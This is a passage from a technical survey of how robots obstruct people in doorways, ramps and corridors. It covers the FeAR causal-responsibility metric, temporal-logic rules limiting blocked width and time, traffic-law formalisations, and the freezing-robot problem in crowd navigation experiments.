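Here *n*actual is the number of feasible actions that *j* has, given what *i* actually does. *n*expected is the number that *j* would have if *i* made its expected move, or "move de rigueur", which is the action that the norms of the situation prescribe. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero, and the researchers limit the score to the range from −1 to 1. They call *i*'s behavior assertive if the score is positive, meaning that *i* leaves *j* fewer options than expected, and courteous if the score is negative, meaning that *i* leaves *j* more. A score of 1 means that *i* has left *j* no feasible action.

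For example, suppose a person near a doorway would have nine feasible actions if a robot drove through it as expected. If the robot instead stops in the doorway and leaves the person only three, its score is (9 − 3)/9, or about 0.67.

The score depends on both the actual move and the expected one. In one demonstration, two agents stood in a single lane and the agent behind moved forward one cell, leaving the agent in front with five feasible actions. If the norm was to stay put, which would have left the agent in front with six, the agent behind scored 0.17. If the norm was to move one cell, it scored zero. If the norm was to move two cells, it scored −0.25, which means the same move counted as courteous.

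*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with continuous movement. An action is a constant acceleration in some direction, held for a short time. Since there are infinitely many, the researchers divide the range of accelerations into small blocks and count a block as feasible only if every acceleration in it avoids a collision. They then use the total size of the feasible blocks in place of the number of actions.

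Their opening example is a robot that makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path while the pedestrian slows down to let it through. The robot scores 0.3 towards the pedestrian, and the pedestrian −0.1 towards the robot. The researchers then worked through twelve arrangements of two or three agents, and several of the results bear on obstruction:

- When two paths crossed, an agent that slowed down scored 0.1 because it stayed in the other's way. When it sped up, it scored −0.2 because it got out of the way sooner. Slowing down is therefore not always considerate.
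- Walls made scores more extreme. Taking options away from someone who has few to begin with removes a larger share of them, so the same movement scores higher in a corridor than in an open hall.
- An agent caught between two others braked and hit the one behind, passed safely, or accelerated and hit the one in front. The scores of the other two towards it were 0.2 and 0.1 in all three versions.

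The last result makes FeAR useful for the ramp case. The robot's score towards the wheelchair user does not depend on whether that person waits, turns back or goes into the road, so nobody has to decide how much of the blame they share. The driver's later conduct also does not change the score for the moment when the robot blocked the ramp. The researchers stress that FeAR measures only causal responsibility, and that blame or legal liability also depends on factors such as what somebody knew and intended.

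A robot could also use FeAR to choose its next action. In a simulation of eight agents in each other's way, the researchers scored one agent's possible accelerations by their effect on the others. The best choice depended on how they combined the scores. Minimizing the average allowed a benefit to one agent to offset a burden on another, while minimizing the highest score protected whoever was worst off. The highest score is the better guide for obstruction, because the average could stay low even if the robot trapped a wheelchair user, as long as many other people could walk around it. However, the robot has to predict what everyone else will do before calculating the scores, and the researchers consider the calculation too slow for real-time use.

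### Why a parked robot can score zero

In the twelve arrangements, the expected move was to keep the current speed and direction. A robot already at rest was therefore expected to stay at rest. If it does, its actual and expected moves are the same and its score is zero, however badly it blocks the way.

This follows from the definition, since anyone who makes their expected move scores zero. The table shows how the result for the robot parked in the doorway in the earlier example changes when a different move is expected. The figure of five actions for a robot that moves partly aside is invented, like the others.

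| Expected move | Feasible actions the person would have | Feasible actions the person has | FeAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its present speed of zero | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Move partly aside | 5 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Leave the doorway | 9 | 3 | 0.67 |

George and colleagues' counts for the single lane lead to the same conclusion. The agent behind has four feasible actions if the one in front stays put, five if it moves one cell forward and six if it moves two. The agent in front therefore scores zero for staying put if it is expected to stay, 0.20 if it is expected to move one cell and 0.33 if it is expected to move two.

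George and colleagues recognize that the right expected move depends on the place. Standing still to look at the shelves is fine in a supermarket aisle, but stopping a car in a fast lane is not. They suggest several ways to choose the expected move, including a standard model of crowds in which people move away from one another. In a doorway, that model might only push the robot straight back along the person's route. They also mention using a machine's default or fail-safe action, which would be a bad choice for obstruction because the usual fail-safe action is to stop. Serve's robot would then have scored zero for stopping in Mark Chaney's way.

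An operator therefore cannot use FeAR to decide whether a robot should have been in the doorway, because the operator has to answer that question when choosing the expected move. In some places, existing rules provide the answer. If a rule forbids parking in an exit corridor, for example, the expected move for a robot standing there is to leave. A robot with a dead motor cannot leave, so its score at that moment is little help in judging responsibility. The mistake may have been sending it through the doorway with a fault, but the 2023 and 2025 versions of FeAR both cover only one short period and leave out what led up to it.

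The definition of a feasible action also needs care. FeAR gives every feasible action equal weight. If a robot blocks only the action that leads through a door, the person's options fall from nine to eight and the robot scores 0.11, even if that door is the only way out of a fire. FeAR also counts standing still in a room that is filling with smoke as feasible, because it avoids a collision.

George and colleagues say that other definitions are possible, such as one that excludes breaches of traffic rules. For egress, an operator could count only a person's separate routes to safety. In the smoke case, the robot reduces the routes from one to zero and scores 1. In the spare-exit case, it reduces them from two to one and scores 0.5, even though nobody loses any time. In the ramp case, it scores 0.5 if the road counts as a route and 1 if it does not. An operator who counts the road accepts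 a detour through traffic as a way past the robot.

### Several robots in the way

Individual scores can also miss an obstruction that two or more robots create together. Suppose two robots stand in the doorway and either one alone would cut the person's feasible actions from nine to three. If one left, the person would still have three, so each robot's score is (3 − 3)/3, or zero. The 2025 version had the same problem. Two agents closed in on a third from both sides and left it no feasible action, yet each scored zero.

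In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this by replacing all the group members' actions at once with their expected moves. If both robots left the doorway, the person would have nine feasible actions, so the pair's score is (9 − 3)/9, or 0.67.

The researchers demonstrated this on the grid with a robot cutting across the paths of seven pedestrians. By individual scores, the robot restricted three of them, but by group scores it contributed to restricting all seven. In one case, the robot and a pedestrian both blocked the same two actions of someone else, so neither had any effect alone. The researchers call this a coupled influence. They also identify mediated influences, where an agent has no effect alone but adds to the restriction that others impose.

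They then ran three kinds of random simulation with eight agents, taking 250 cases from each. Group effects were strongest when all the agents crossed an intersection aggressively, and weakened as the other agents got farther from the affected agent. The agents did not learn or react to one another, so the results don't show how often group effects occur in real corridors.

Group scores matter for fleets because adding robots can lower each robot's individual score. Suppose two robots, each 0.6 m wide, stand at opposite edges of a 2 m sidewalk. They leave too little room for a wheelchair, but either could reopen the way by leaving. If a third robot stands between them, removing any one still leaves the way too narrow, so each robot's score falls even though the obstruction is worse. An operator who relied on individual scores could conclude that no robot was responsible for a pile-up like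 Coco's in Chicago.

The group version does not solve the problem of parked robots. In all of its demonstrations, the expected move was to stay put, so a fleet parked across an exit would score zero unless the operator chose a different expected move.

### Forbidding the act or its results

A rule can forbid blocking whatever the outcome, forbid its foreseeable results, such as injury and serious delay, or forbid both. These options treat the three cases differently and require the robot to predict different things.

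| What the rule forbids | Smoke case | Ramp case | Spare-exit case | What the robot must predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Violation as soon as the robot blocks the exit | Violation as soon as the robot blocks the ramp | Violation | Where it will be, for how long, and how much room will remain |
| Foreseeable injury or delay | Violation only if the fire counts as foreseeable | Violation if the detour and the collision count as foreseeable | No violation | Who will need the way, what they will do instead, and how others will respond |
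| Both | Violation | Violation | Violation, but without a harmful result | All of the above |

Under an act-based rule, the robot does not have to predict whether anyone will come. It still has to predict whether it can get all the way through a doorway, and whether a trolley or another robot will narrow the remaining gap. The disadvantage is that the rule also forbids harmless obstructions, like the one in the spare-exit case. It must also make an exception for driving through doorways, or the robot could never use one.

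A result-based rule would let the robot stop in an exit that nobody needs at the time, but when emergencies are rare, stops that each look sensible can add up to a serious risk. Suppose a building has one serious fire every ten years, equally likely at any time. The chance that it starts during a particular ten-minute stop is about one in 500,000, so a planner could easily accept the stop. If robots make 20 such stops a day in the same exit, one after another, they block it for 200 of the day's 1,440 minutes, and the chance that a robot is in the exit when the fire starts is 14%. An engineer could give the planner an enormous penalty for injuries in a fire, but its decisions would then depend on the engineer's guesses about the right penalty and the frequency of fires.

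The ramp case requires even more prediction, because the robot would have to estimate whether a wheelchair user will arrive, whether they will wait or use the road, and whether a driver will see them. An error in any of these estimates could make a dangerous stop look harmless. A designer could avoid the calculation by ignoring every harm that involves another person's decision, but that would exclude one of the most obvious dangers of blocking a ramp.

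The designer can instead do most of the predicting in advance. They can foresee that people will need exits in a fire and that a blocked ramp may send someone into the road. Those are good reasons to forbid robots from blocking exits and ramps, and a robot can follow that rule without predicting either event. Emily Ackerman's experience in Pittsburgh would be enough to justify the rule for ramps.

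Result-based rules are more useful where obstruction is usually minor and people can easily go round, as in a wide hospital lobby. They can also cover harms that a fixed-width rule would miss, as when a robot leaves enough room for pedestrians but stands where paramedics need to work. Sometimes blocking is the lesser harm, as when a robot has to stop in a doorway to avoid hitting a child. An operator who combines the two kinds of rule therefore has to decide in advance which one takes priority, and how soon the robot must clear the doorway afterwards.

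## Writing the rule over the robot's whole movement

A non-obstruction rule has to cover the robot's trajectory, including how long it stays and what it does next. A photograph of a robot in a doorway does not show whether the robot is passing through or parked, so it cannot show whether the robot has broken a rule. A cart rolling towards a doorway may look harmless in a photograph, but if there is a trolley just beyond the opening, the cart will have to stop between the doorposts.

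Engineers can write such a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on measured quantities over time, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. Someone still has to choose the numbers in the rule, but a programmer and an inspector who then check the same log against it will get the same answer, which ordinary wording doesn't guarantee.

### The parts of a formula

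Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain the language with the example of a robot that patrols an office. The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a threshold. The most useful predicate for obstruction is *c* ≥ *w*, meaning that the clear width at a place is at least the required width. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →) join predicates together, and three operators add time:

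- G, "always": G (*c* ≥ *w*) means that the way is wide enough at every moment.
- F, "eventually": F≤10 (*c* ≥ *w*) means that the way is wide enough at some moment in the next 10 seconds, counting the present one.
- U, "until": *A* U *B* means that *A* holds at every moment until *B* becomes true, and that *B* does become true.

STL also gives each trajectory a score, its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The score of *c* ≥ *w* at one moment is the margin *c* − *w*, in metres. "Always" takes the lowest score in the period, because a single violation breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the highest, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. For *A* U *B*, the software calculates the lower of *B*'s score at each moment when *B* could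 end the wait and *A*'s lowest score before that moment. The highest of these results is the score of *A* U *B*.

Much of the work on traffic law uses two languages related to signal temporal logic (STL). Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same operators but no time limits, and metric temporal logic (MTL) adds them. Both use statements that are either true or false, such as "the car is at a standstill", whereas STL uses measured quantities.

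### Four rules for a robot

The time limits in these four rules are only examples.

| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| G (*c* ≥ *w*) | At every moment, the way is wide enough. |
| G (*c* < *w* → F≤10 (*c* ≥ *w*)) | Whenever the way is too narrow, it is wide enough again within 10 seconds. |
| G (*at a doorway* → (*outside it* U *room beyond*)) | Whenever the robot comes to a doorway, it stays outside until there is room for it beyond. |
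| G (*alarm starts* → F≤60 G≤1800 (*at a holding point*)) | Whenever an alarm starts, the robot is at a holding point within 60 seconds and then stays there for 30 minutes. |

The first rule suits places that a robot never needs to narrow, such as the floor in front of a fire exit. It would keep a robot out of any doorway too small to share with a person, so the second rule is needed for places the robot has to pass through. A cart that drives straight through at normal speed easily meets the second rule.

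The doorway rule resembles a rule for British drivers. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, give an LTL version of the Highway Code's rule for stop signs, in which a car waits at the line until there is a safe gap in the traffic. Their formula also requires the gap to last until the car enters. A robot needs the same addition, because someone could push a trolley into the space after the robot has checked it:

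*outside* U (*room beyond* and (*room beyond* U *robot enters*))

The formula has another flaw, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. If a bed stands beyond the door all night, a robot that waits outside breaks the rule. Adding "or G (*outside*)" allows it to wait indefinitely. Planning research already uses rules of this kind. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a simulated mission in which a robot may not pass through a gate until it has reached a charging area.

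The alarm rule needs the G after the F. Without it, a robot could reach the holding point after 20 seconds, drive back into the corridor and still comply.

### Scoring one trace

Suppose a sensor measures the clear width at one point in the 2.44 m hospital corridor every five seconds while a cart stops there. The cart starts flush against the wall, drifts 0.10 m away from it, returns to the wall and leaves. The clear width must be at least 1.52 m.

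| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear width (m) | 2.44 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 2.44 |
| Margin (m) | +0.92 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.92 |
| Best margin within 10 s | +0.92 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.92 | – | – |
| Best margin within 5 s | +0.92 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.92 | – |

The score for "always wide enough" is the lowest margin in the trace, −0.09, so the trace fails. For "wide enough again within 10 seconds", the software finds the highest margin in the 10 seconds after each sample. It can do this only for the first four samples, because the later ones would need measurements from after the end of the trace. The lowest of these four results is +0.01, so the trace passes. With a limit of five seconds, the score at the 10-second sample is −0.09, and the trace fails.

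The pass is fragile because its score is only +0.01. In theory, no error of less than 1 cm in the measured widths would change the verdict, but lidar errors can easily be larger. The 0.01 also comes only from rounding. The true score is zero, which does not determine whether the trace passes. An operator who wants a reliable pass should require a larger margin, such as 5 cm.

Sampling every five seconds also leaves the length of the obstruction uncertain. The way became too narrow between 5 and 10 seconds and wide enough again between 15 and 20. The obstruction therefore lasted between 5 and 15 seconds, and it may have broken the 10-second rule even though the samples passed. Sampling every half second would reduce this uncertainty to about a second.

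The score is in metres and does not reflect how long an obstruction lasts. Under "always wide enough", a cart that leaves 1.43 m scores −0.09 whether it does so for one second or all day. Tumova and colleagues mention a separate measure, temporal robustness, for how much earlier or later events could happen without changing whether the rule is met.

### Giving way for an instant

A robot can meet the second rule while blocking the way almost all the time. Suppose it leaves the way wide enough for one second in every ten. The robot complies, because whenever the way is too narrow, it is wide enough again within 10 seconds. Yet it blocks the way for 54 minutes of every hour. A wheelchair user moving at 1 m/s needs nearly three seconds to get past a 1.5 m cart, so the one-second openings are too short to use. Miami-Dade's draft limit of 30 minutes per stop had the same weakness.

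Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that rules of this form do not require the recovery to last. They propose a formula with two time limits, one for how soon the system must recover and one for how long the recovery must then hold. Applied to a corridor, it becomes:

G (*c* < *w* → ((*c* < *w*) U≤10 G<30 (*c* ≥ *w*)))

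Plain STL can still express the rule that whenever the way is too narrow, it must be wide enough again within 10 seconds and then stay so for at least 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues score such a rule with two numbers, how long before the deadline the way reopens and how long beyond the minimum it stays open. If the robot reopens the way after 7 seconds and keeps it open for 45, it scores (3, 15). For obstruction, these two times are more informative than a margin in metres.

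But the robot can still block the way for 10 seconds in every 40, or 15 minutes an hour. To prevent this, the rule has to limit the total blocked time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator, C, that adds up the time for which a condition holds within a window. It sets a minimum, so a maximum on blocked time has to become a minimum on open time. A limit of 60 seconds an hour becomes:

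G C(3540 of 3600) (*c* ≥ *w*)

In any period of 3,600 seconds, the way must be wide enough for at least 3,540 seconds. The robot that gives way for one second in ten leaves it wide enough for only 360. Because of the G, the limit applies to every 60-minute period, not just to each clock hour, so a robot cannot block the way for 60 seconds at 9:59 and another 60 at 10:00.

The C operator's score is also simple to compute. If the way must be open at four of the six samples in the trace above, the score is the fourth-highest margin, +0.01. If it must be open at five, the score is the fifth-highest, −0.09.

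Chen and colleagues say that STL cannot express a limit of this kind, although it can for a short sampled trace if the rule lists every acceptable combination. There are 15 ways to choose four samples out of six, but the list for 3,540 out of 3,600 would be far too long to write out. Without the new operator, an engineer could have the software keep a running total, *b*, of the seconds blocked in the past hour. The rule G (*b* ≤ 60) is then plain STL, because *b* is another measured quantity. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) similarly allows a predicate to contain a sum over time. The idea is older than STL. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) describes the Duration Calculus, a logic from 1991 that can measure how long a state lasts.

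A hospital could refine its rule by setting stepped limits on width, like the voltage limits in Chen and colleagues' main example, a standard for electricity grids. The standard forbids voltages above twice the normal peak. It allows voltages above 1.7 times the peak for 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, above 1.4 times for 3 milliseconds and above 1.3 times for 16 milliseconds. Similarly, the hospital might let the clear width fall below 1.52 m for up to 60 seconds an hour, but below 0.91 m, the width of a wheelchair route, for only 10 seconds.

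The limit on total time should supplement the limit on each spell, not replace it. Both limits apply to each place, not each robot, so *c* must account for all the robots there.

### Precedents in traffic law

The closest worked examples come from researchers who translate traffic law for self-driving cars. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote German motorway rules in MTL. They first restated each law in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, using court decisions to fill the gaps, and only then wrote the formula. Three of the rules concern obstruction:

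| Rule | Formula, with the conditions in words | What the conditions mean |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | G (not *slow vehicle ahead* → *preserves flow*) | The car is less than 54 km/h below the highest speed open to it. |
| No stopping | G (not (*in congestion* or *standing vehicle ahead*) → not *at a standstill*) | A standstill is a speed of at most 0.01 m/s. |
| Emergency lane | G ((*in congestion* or *slow-moving traffic*) → *keeps to its side*) | On a road at least 7 m wide, cars in the leftmost lane keep to the left edge and all others keep right. |

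The no-stopping rule would need changes before it could apply to a robot. A cart creeping through a doorway at 2 cm/s would not break the rule, because it is not at a standstill, even though it takes more than a minute to move its own length. On the motorway, a car moving this slowly would break the traffic-flow rule. The exception for a standing vehicle ahead is also too broad for a corridor. If ten carts queue in an exit corridor, only the first breaks the rule, because each of the others has a standing vehicle in front of it.

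The emergency-lane rule is the best model for egress because drivers must open the lane as soon as traffic slows, before any ambulance appears. However, it specifies where each car must drive without measuring the resulting gap. A car in the leftmost lane complies if it is within 0.1 m of the lane's edge. In the hospital corridor, the same tolerance would let a cart break the 1.52 m requirement.

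Maierhofer and colleagues' rule on following distance gives a car three seconds to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in. A robot could have a similar allowance when somebody else causes the obstruction, for example by leaving a trolley opposite the robot and making the corridor too narrow.

The researchers checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% kept a safe distance throughout and 78% obeyed the speed limits, while 99.8% obeyed the traffic-flow rule. Compliance with the no-stopping and emergency-lane rules was 100%, but no vehicle stopped in the recordings and no situation called for an emergency lane, so these scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms. An "if … then" rule holds automatically when its condition never occurs, so a robot's test report should state how often each rule's condition occurred. Each recording lasted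 only several seconds, which is too short to test a limit on blocked time per hour.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends the work to intersections and tests the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. Intersections are more like the places where sidewalk robots cause trouble, but the rules assume that the car has an unobstructed view, and they leave out pedestrians, cyclists, congestion and waiting inside the intersection.

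*LawBreaker* (2022) translates Chinese traffic law into a language based on STL, then searches for situations in which self-driving software breaks the law. The language could express 57 of the 60 articles that constrain a vehicle's behaviour. One exception is the duty to obey ferry staff, and a hospital robot's duty to obey nurses would be just as hard to formalize. The formula for junctions without traffic lights requires a car to stop until no vehicle with priority is ahead. A robot following this rule on a curb ramp would create a deadlock, because it would wait for a wheelchair user to go first while blocking their way.

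A formula for making way for emergency vehicles avoids this problem by specifying where to stop. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws into a version of LTL for records of finite length. Several models propose formulas, software finds sequences of events on which the formulas disagree, and a model judges which sequences the law allows. The models then revise their formulas. For the emergency-vehicle law, the result was:

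G ((*emergency vehicle approaching* and not *officer directing traffic*) → F (*pulled over* and ((*pulled over* U *released*) or G (*pulled over*))))

Whenever an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and no officer is directing traffic, the car must eventually pull over. It must then stay there until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer directs traffic, or for the rest of the record if neither happens. "Pulled over" means stopped at the edge of the road and clear of any junction. A robot's alarm rule could borrow this structure, with a holding point in place of the roadside. But the "eventually" has no deadline, because the law requires only that drivers act as quickly as conditions permit. A car that pulled over ten minutes later would satisfy the formula if the emergency vehicle was still approaching, so the robot's version needs the 60-second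 limit.

To check the translations, Saha and colleagues took a shortest sequence of events that broke each formula and had people judge whether it also broke the law. It did for 89 of the 106 laws they reviewed. A formula could pass this check and still be wrong, because only one sequence was judged per law. The translations also often dropped limits given in feet or miles per hour, which is a serious drawback for rules about width and time.

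### What STL covers in social navigation

Researchers have also used STL for robots that move among people, but their formulas mostly concern the robot's own task and movement. In *CBF-Based Motion Planning for Socially Responsible Robot Navigation Guaranteeing STL Specification* (Ruo, Sabattini and Villani, 2024), a robot must reach a goal within a time limit while obeying speed limits and avoiding obstacles. In the paper's simulation, a robot with 60 seconds for four tasks finished in 47, so it could have stopped in a doorway for some of the remaining 13 seconds and still met its deadline. A related paper, *CBF-Based STL Motion Planning for Social Navigation in Crowded Environment* (2024), applies the approach to a robot that accompanies a person side by side.

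In *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation*, Shamsah and Zhao (2023) trained a path planner for a two-legged robot on recordings of crowds. Their STL formulas limit the robot's walking speed and how sharply it turns between steps, to keep it from falling. The planner learns its social behaviour from the recordings, and a separate constraint prevents collisions. If the people in the recordings tended to stop in doorways, the formulas would not keep the robot from doing the same.

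The nearest indoor example, in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018), is a robot that guides visitors round a museum and should not enter an occupied passage. The robot may break this soft requirement if it cannot otherwise complete the tour. The rule could prevent some obstructions, but it would not stop the robot from waiting in an empty passage that somebody then needs.

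No published STL rule appears to require a robot to leave people a given width or to reopen their way within a given time. STL can express such rules, since the first two above need only one predicate, but the clear width is probably difficult to measure. A robot can measure its own speed and position fairly well, but to calculate the clear width it also needs the positions of walls, trolleys and other robots.

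### People and routes the robot does not know about

A rule about clear width applies whether or not the robot has detected anyone. This matters when a robot stands against a closed door, because it cannot detect a person waiting on the other side. If the rule were "if someone is waiting, reopen the way within 10 seconds", it would never be triggered, and the robot would get a perfect score while blocking that person's way.

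The robot may still be unable to see part of the floor. Suppose it stands flush against one corridor wall and its sensors can't see a 0.6 m strip along the opposite wall. The clear width is 1.53 m if the strip is empty and 0.93 m if a trolley fills it, so the score lies between −0.59 and +0.01.

Monitoring software can already work with ranges like this. Chen and colleagues' monitor for the C operator calculates the lowest and highest scores possible when part of the record is missing. They use it for measurements that have not arrived yet, but the same calculation would work for floor the robot cannot see. To avoid obstructing people, the robot should act on the lowest score and wait somewhere else. Similarly, Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules limit a car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance it can see. The equivalent for a doorway is to treat unseen floor beyond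 it as occupied.

A robot may also not know that a corridor is an escape route. If a stricter rule for exit corridors applies only where the map labels them, a robot can park in an unlabelled one without breaking the rule. Labels can also become outdated. When builders close one stairway, the corridor to the other may suddenly become the only way out. A safer default is to treat every passage as an escape route unless a responsible person has marked it otherwise. A missing label then leaves the robot with fewer places to wait but does not put anybody at risk.

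### Numbers from vague laws

Building codes often give widths, but their wording on time and behaviour is usually vague. Traffic law is hard to translate for the same reason. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) treats choosing thresholds for phrases such as "safe distance" and "move slowly" as a separate step in the translation.

Court rulings sometimes give a number for a vague legal term. German law allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher speed", which the courts have interpreted as 10 km/h faster for trucks. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) apply the same figure to cars because they found no other.

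Without a ruling, careful translators can reach different results. German law also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that one impedes the flow of traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues compare a car's speed with the highest speed it could drive, while Esterle and colleagues cite a definition that compares it with the average speed of the surrounding vehicles. If a car is doing 75 km/h on a road with no speed limit and the surrounding traffic is doing 80, Maierhofer and colleagues' rule counts the car as impeding the flow, because the rule assumes a speed of 132 km/h on such roads. Under the other definition, the car is only 5 km/h below the average, which would hardly count. Comparing speeds with the average would be especially lenient to a fleet of robots, because if they all crawl along a corridor, none of them is slower than the rest.

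Florida's ban on "unreasonably" interfering with pedestrians and California's ban on carts stopping for a "moderate/long term duration" also leave robot operators to choose the numbers. The choice can change the result, as in the worked trace, where the same cart passes with a limit of 10 seconds and fails with a limit of five. An operator should keep these numbers separate from the formula, write down the reason for each beside a plain-language version of the rule, and ask the fire authority or city to approve both. Testing several limits on old logs would show which stops each limit would forbid.

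A formula can also look precise while using vague terms. Before translating Virginia's laws, Saha and colleagues had a language model write 352 basic statements to use in the formulas. One of them was "aggressive driving", so a law that lists several kinds of aggressive driving became simply "always not aggressive driving". Similarly, G (not *obstructing*) is a valid formula, but the inspector still has to decide what counts as obstructing.

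### After the robot has broken the rule

Once the robot has broken the rule "always wide enough", the rule's score no longer rewards clearing the way, so a planner that only maximizes this score may leave the robot where it is. The score is the lowest margin so far, which means it can never rise. In the worked trace, it falls to −0.09 at 10 seconds. After that, leaving at once and staying for an hour both score −0.09, provided that the gap gets no narrower.

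The rules therefore need to include duties that begin when the robot breaks another rule. Such duties are familiar in law, where someone who breaks a contract may then owe compensation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of traffic law for self-driving cars, describes early work that used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to treat laws as obligations that a driver could sometimes break with justification. STL has no word for "ought", but "if … then" can express a duty that follows a breach. The second rule already does this by requiring the robot to reopen the way after making it too narrow.

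The robot may miss that deadline as well, for example because its motor has failed. Two further rules could then apply:

- G (G≤10 (*c* < *w*) → F≤15 (*robot has called for help*))
- G (G≤10 (*c* < *w*) → F≤120 (*c* ≥ *w*))

If the way stays too narrow for 10 seconds, the robot must call for help within 15 seconds of when it first became too narrow, and the way must be open again within two minutes. A robot with a dead motor can still call for help if its radio works, but only the staff can ensure that the way is reopened in time, so the hospital has to assign someone to the job on every shift. Without these rules, a formula would require the broken robot to make a movement it can't make.

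Breaking one rule may also be a reason to relax another. Maierhofer and colleagues' rules forbid cars to brake abruptly without reason, but allow a car that has already lost its safe distance to brake hard to regain it. Likewise, a robot that has blocked a doorway could be allowed to get out by reversing or by passing closer to a wall than usual, as long as it does not hit anyone.

Meeting a later duty, such as calling for help, must not cancel the breach of the original one. Otherwise, a robot could repeatedly stop in doorways and still comply by calling each time. The log should record the original breach even when the robot meets every later deadline, and the blocked time should still count towards the hourly limit.

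## Why avoiding people can make a robot freeze

Measures meant to keep a robot out of people's way can make it freeze by leaving its planner with no acceptable move. In a crowded hall, poor predictions of people's movements can make every path seem blocked. Conflicting rules can also forbid every position the robot could take, even in a corridor with only one person.

### How predictions close off every path

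Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what they called the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, give the example of a robot that oscillates between two directions.

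The problem starts with how the planner predicts where people will go. A common method treats each person separately and assumes that they will keep their current speed and direction, apart from small random changes. While the robot watches someone, each new measurement corrects its estimate, but the planner has no measurements of the future, so its predictions become more uncertain with every step it looks ahead.

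Suppose a robot estimates a person's sideways speed with a standard error of 0.2 m/s. The band that contains the person with 95% probability is about 0.8 m wide after one second and 2.4 m wide after three, which is the full width of the hospital corridor in the earlier examples. Random changes of direction widen the band further. The planner has to avoid such a band for every person nearby, and with enough people the bands cover every path.

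Some researchers have tried to prevent freezing by building more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted uncertainty artificially small, reasoning that the robot would take new measurements and replan before any error mattered. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) accepts that this works in sparse crowds but argues that in dense ones even perfect predictions would not prevent freezing.

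The argument uses the cost that a planner tries to minimize, which combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Normally the planner has to average this cost over all the paths people might take. If it knows exactly where each of *n* people will walk, there is nothing to average, and the cost is simply

*J* = *c*(robot's path, path of person 1, …, path of person *n*)

Each additional person fills more of the floor with a path that the planner cannot change, so the robot's best remaining path gets longer until every path would hit somebody. Less accurate predictions do not help, because uncertainty enlarges the area that people might occupy.

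For example, suppose three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk abreast down the 2.44 m corridor towards a robot 0.6 m wide. If they are evenly spaced, the remaining 0.94 m is split into four gaps of about 0.24 m, and even a planner with perfect predictions of their paths finds no way through. If the three moved over to one side, they would open a single gap of 0.94 m, and people often do this for one another. Trautman's recordings include a group walking shoulder to shoulder who spread out to let through somebody coming the other way.

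The predictions are "perfect" only for people who take no notice of the robot. A prediction that included their reactions would show the gap, but those reactions depend on what the robot does, so the planner cannot predict them before choosing a path. Trautman's solution estimates the robot's path and everyone else's together, and treats any combination in which two of them come too close as very unlikely. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everybody will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

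### The cafeteria experiments

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m through a 20 m² area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Signs at the doors warned patrons about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. People in a crowd could barely see the original robot, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

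The experiment included 488 runs over about three months and used five ways of controlling the robot. The noncooperative planner predicted each person's path separately. Two cooperative planners estimated everyone's paths together, and one of these also allowed for the different places a patron might be heading. A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it estimated to be safe, and human operators drove the robot by remote control.

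A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or wall, neither side was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the test operator had to stop the robot.

| Control method | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative planner | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Cooperative planner with several destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |
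| Reactive planner | 80 | None, by design | – |
| Human operator | 85 | None, by design | – |

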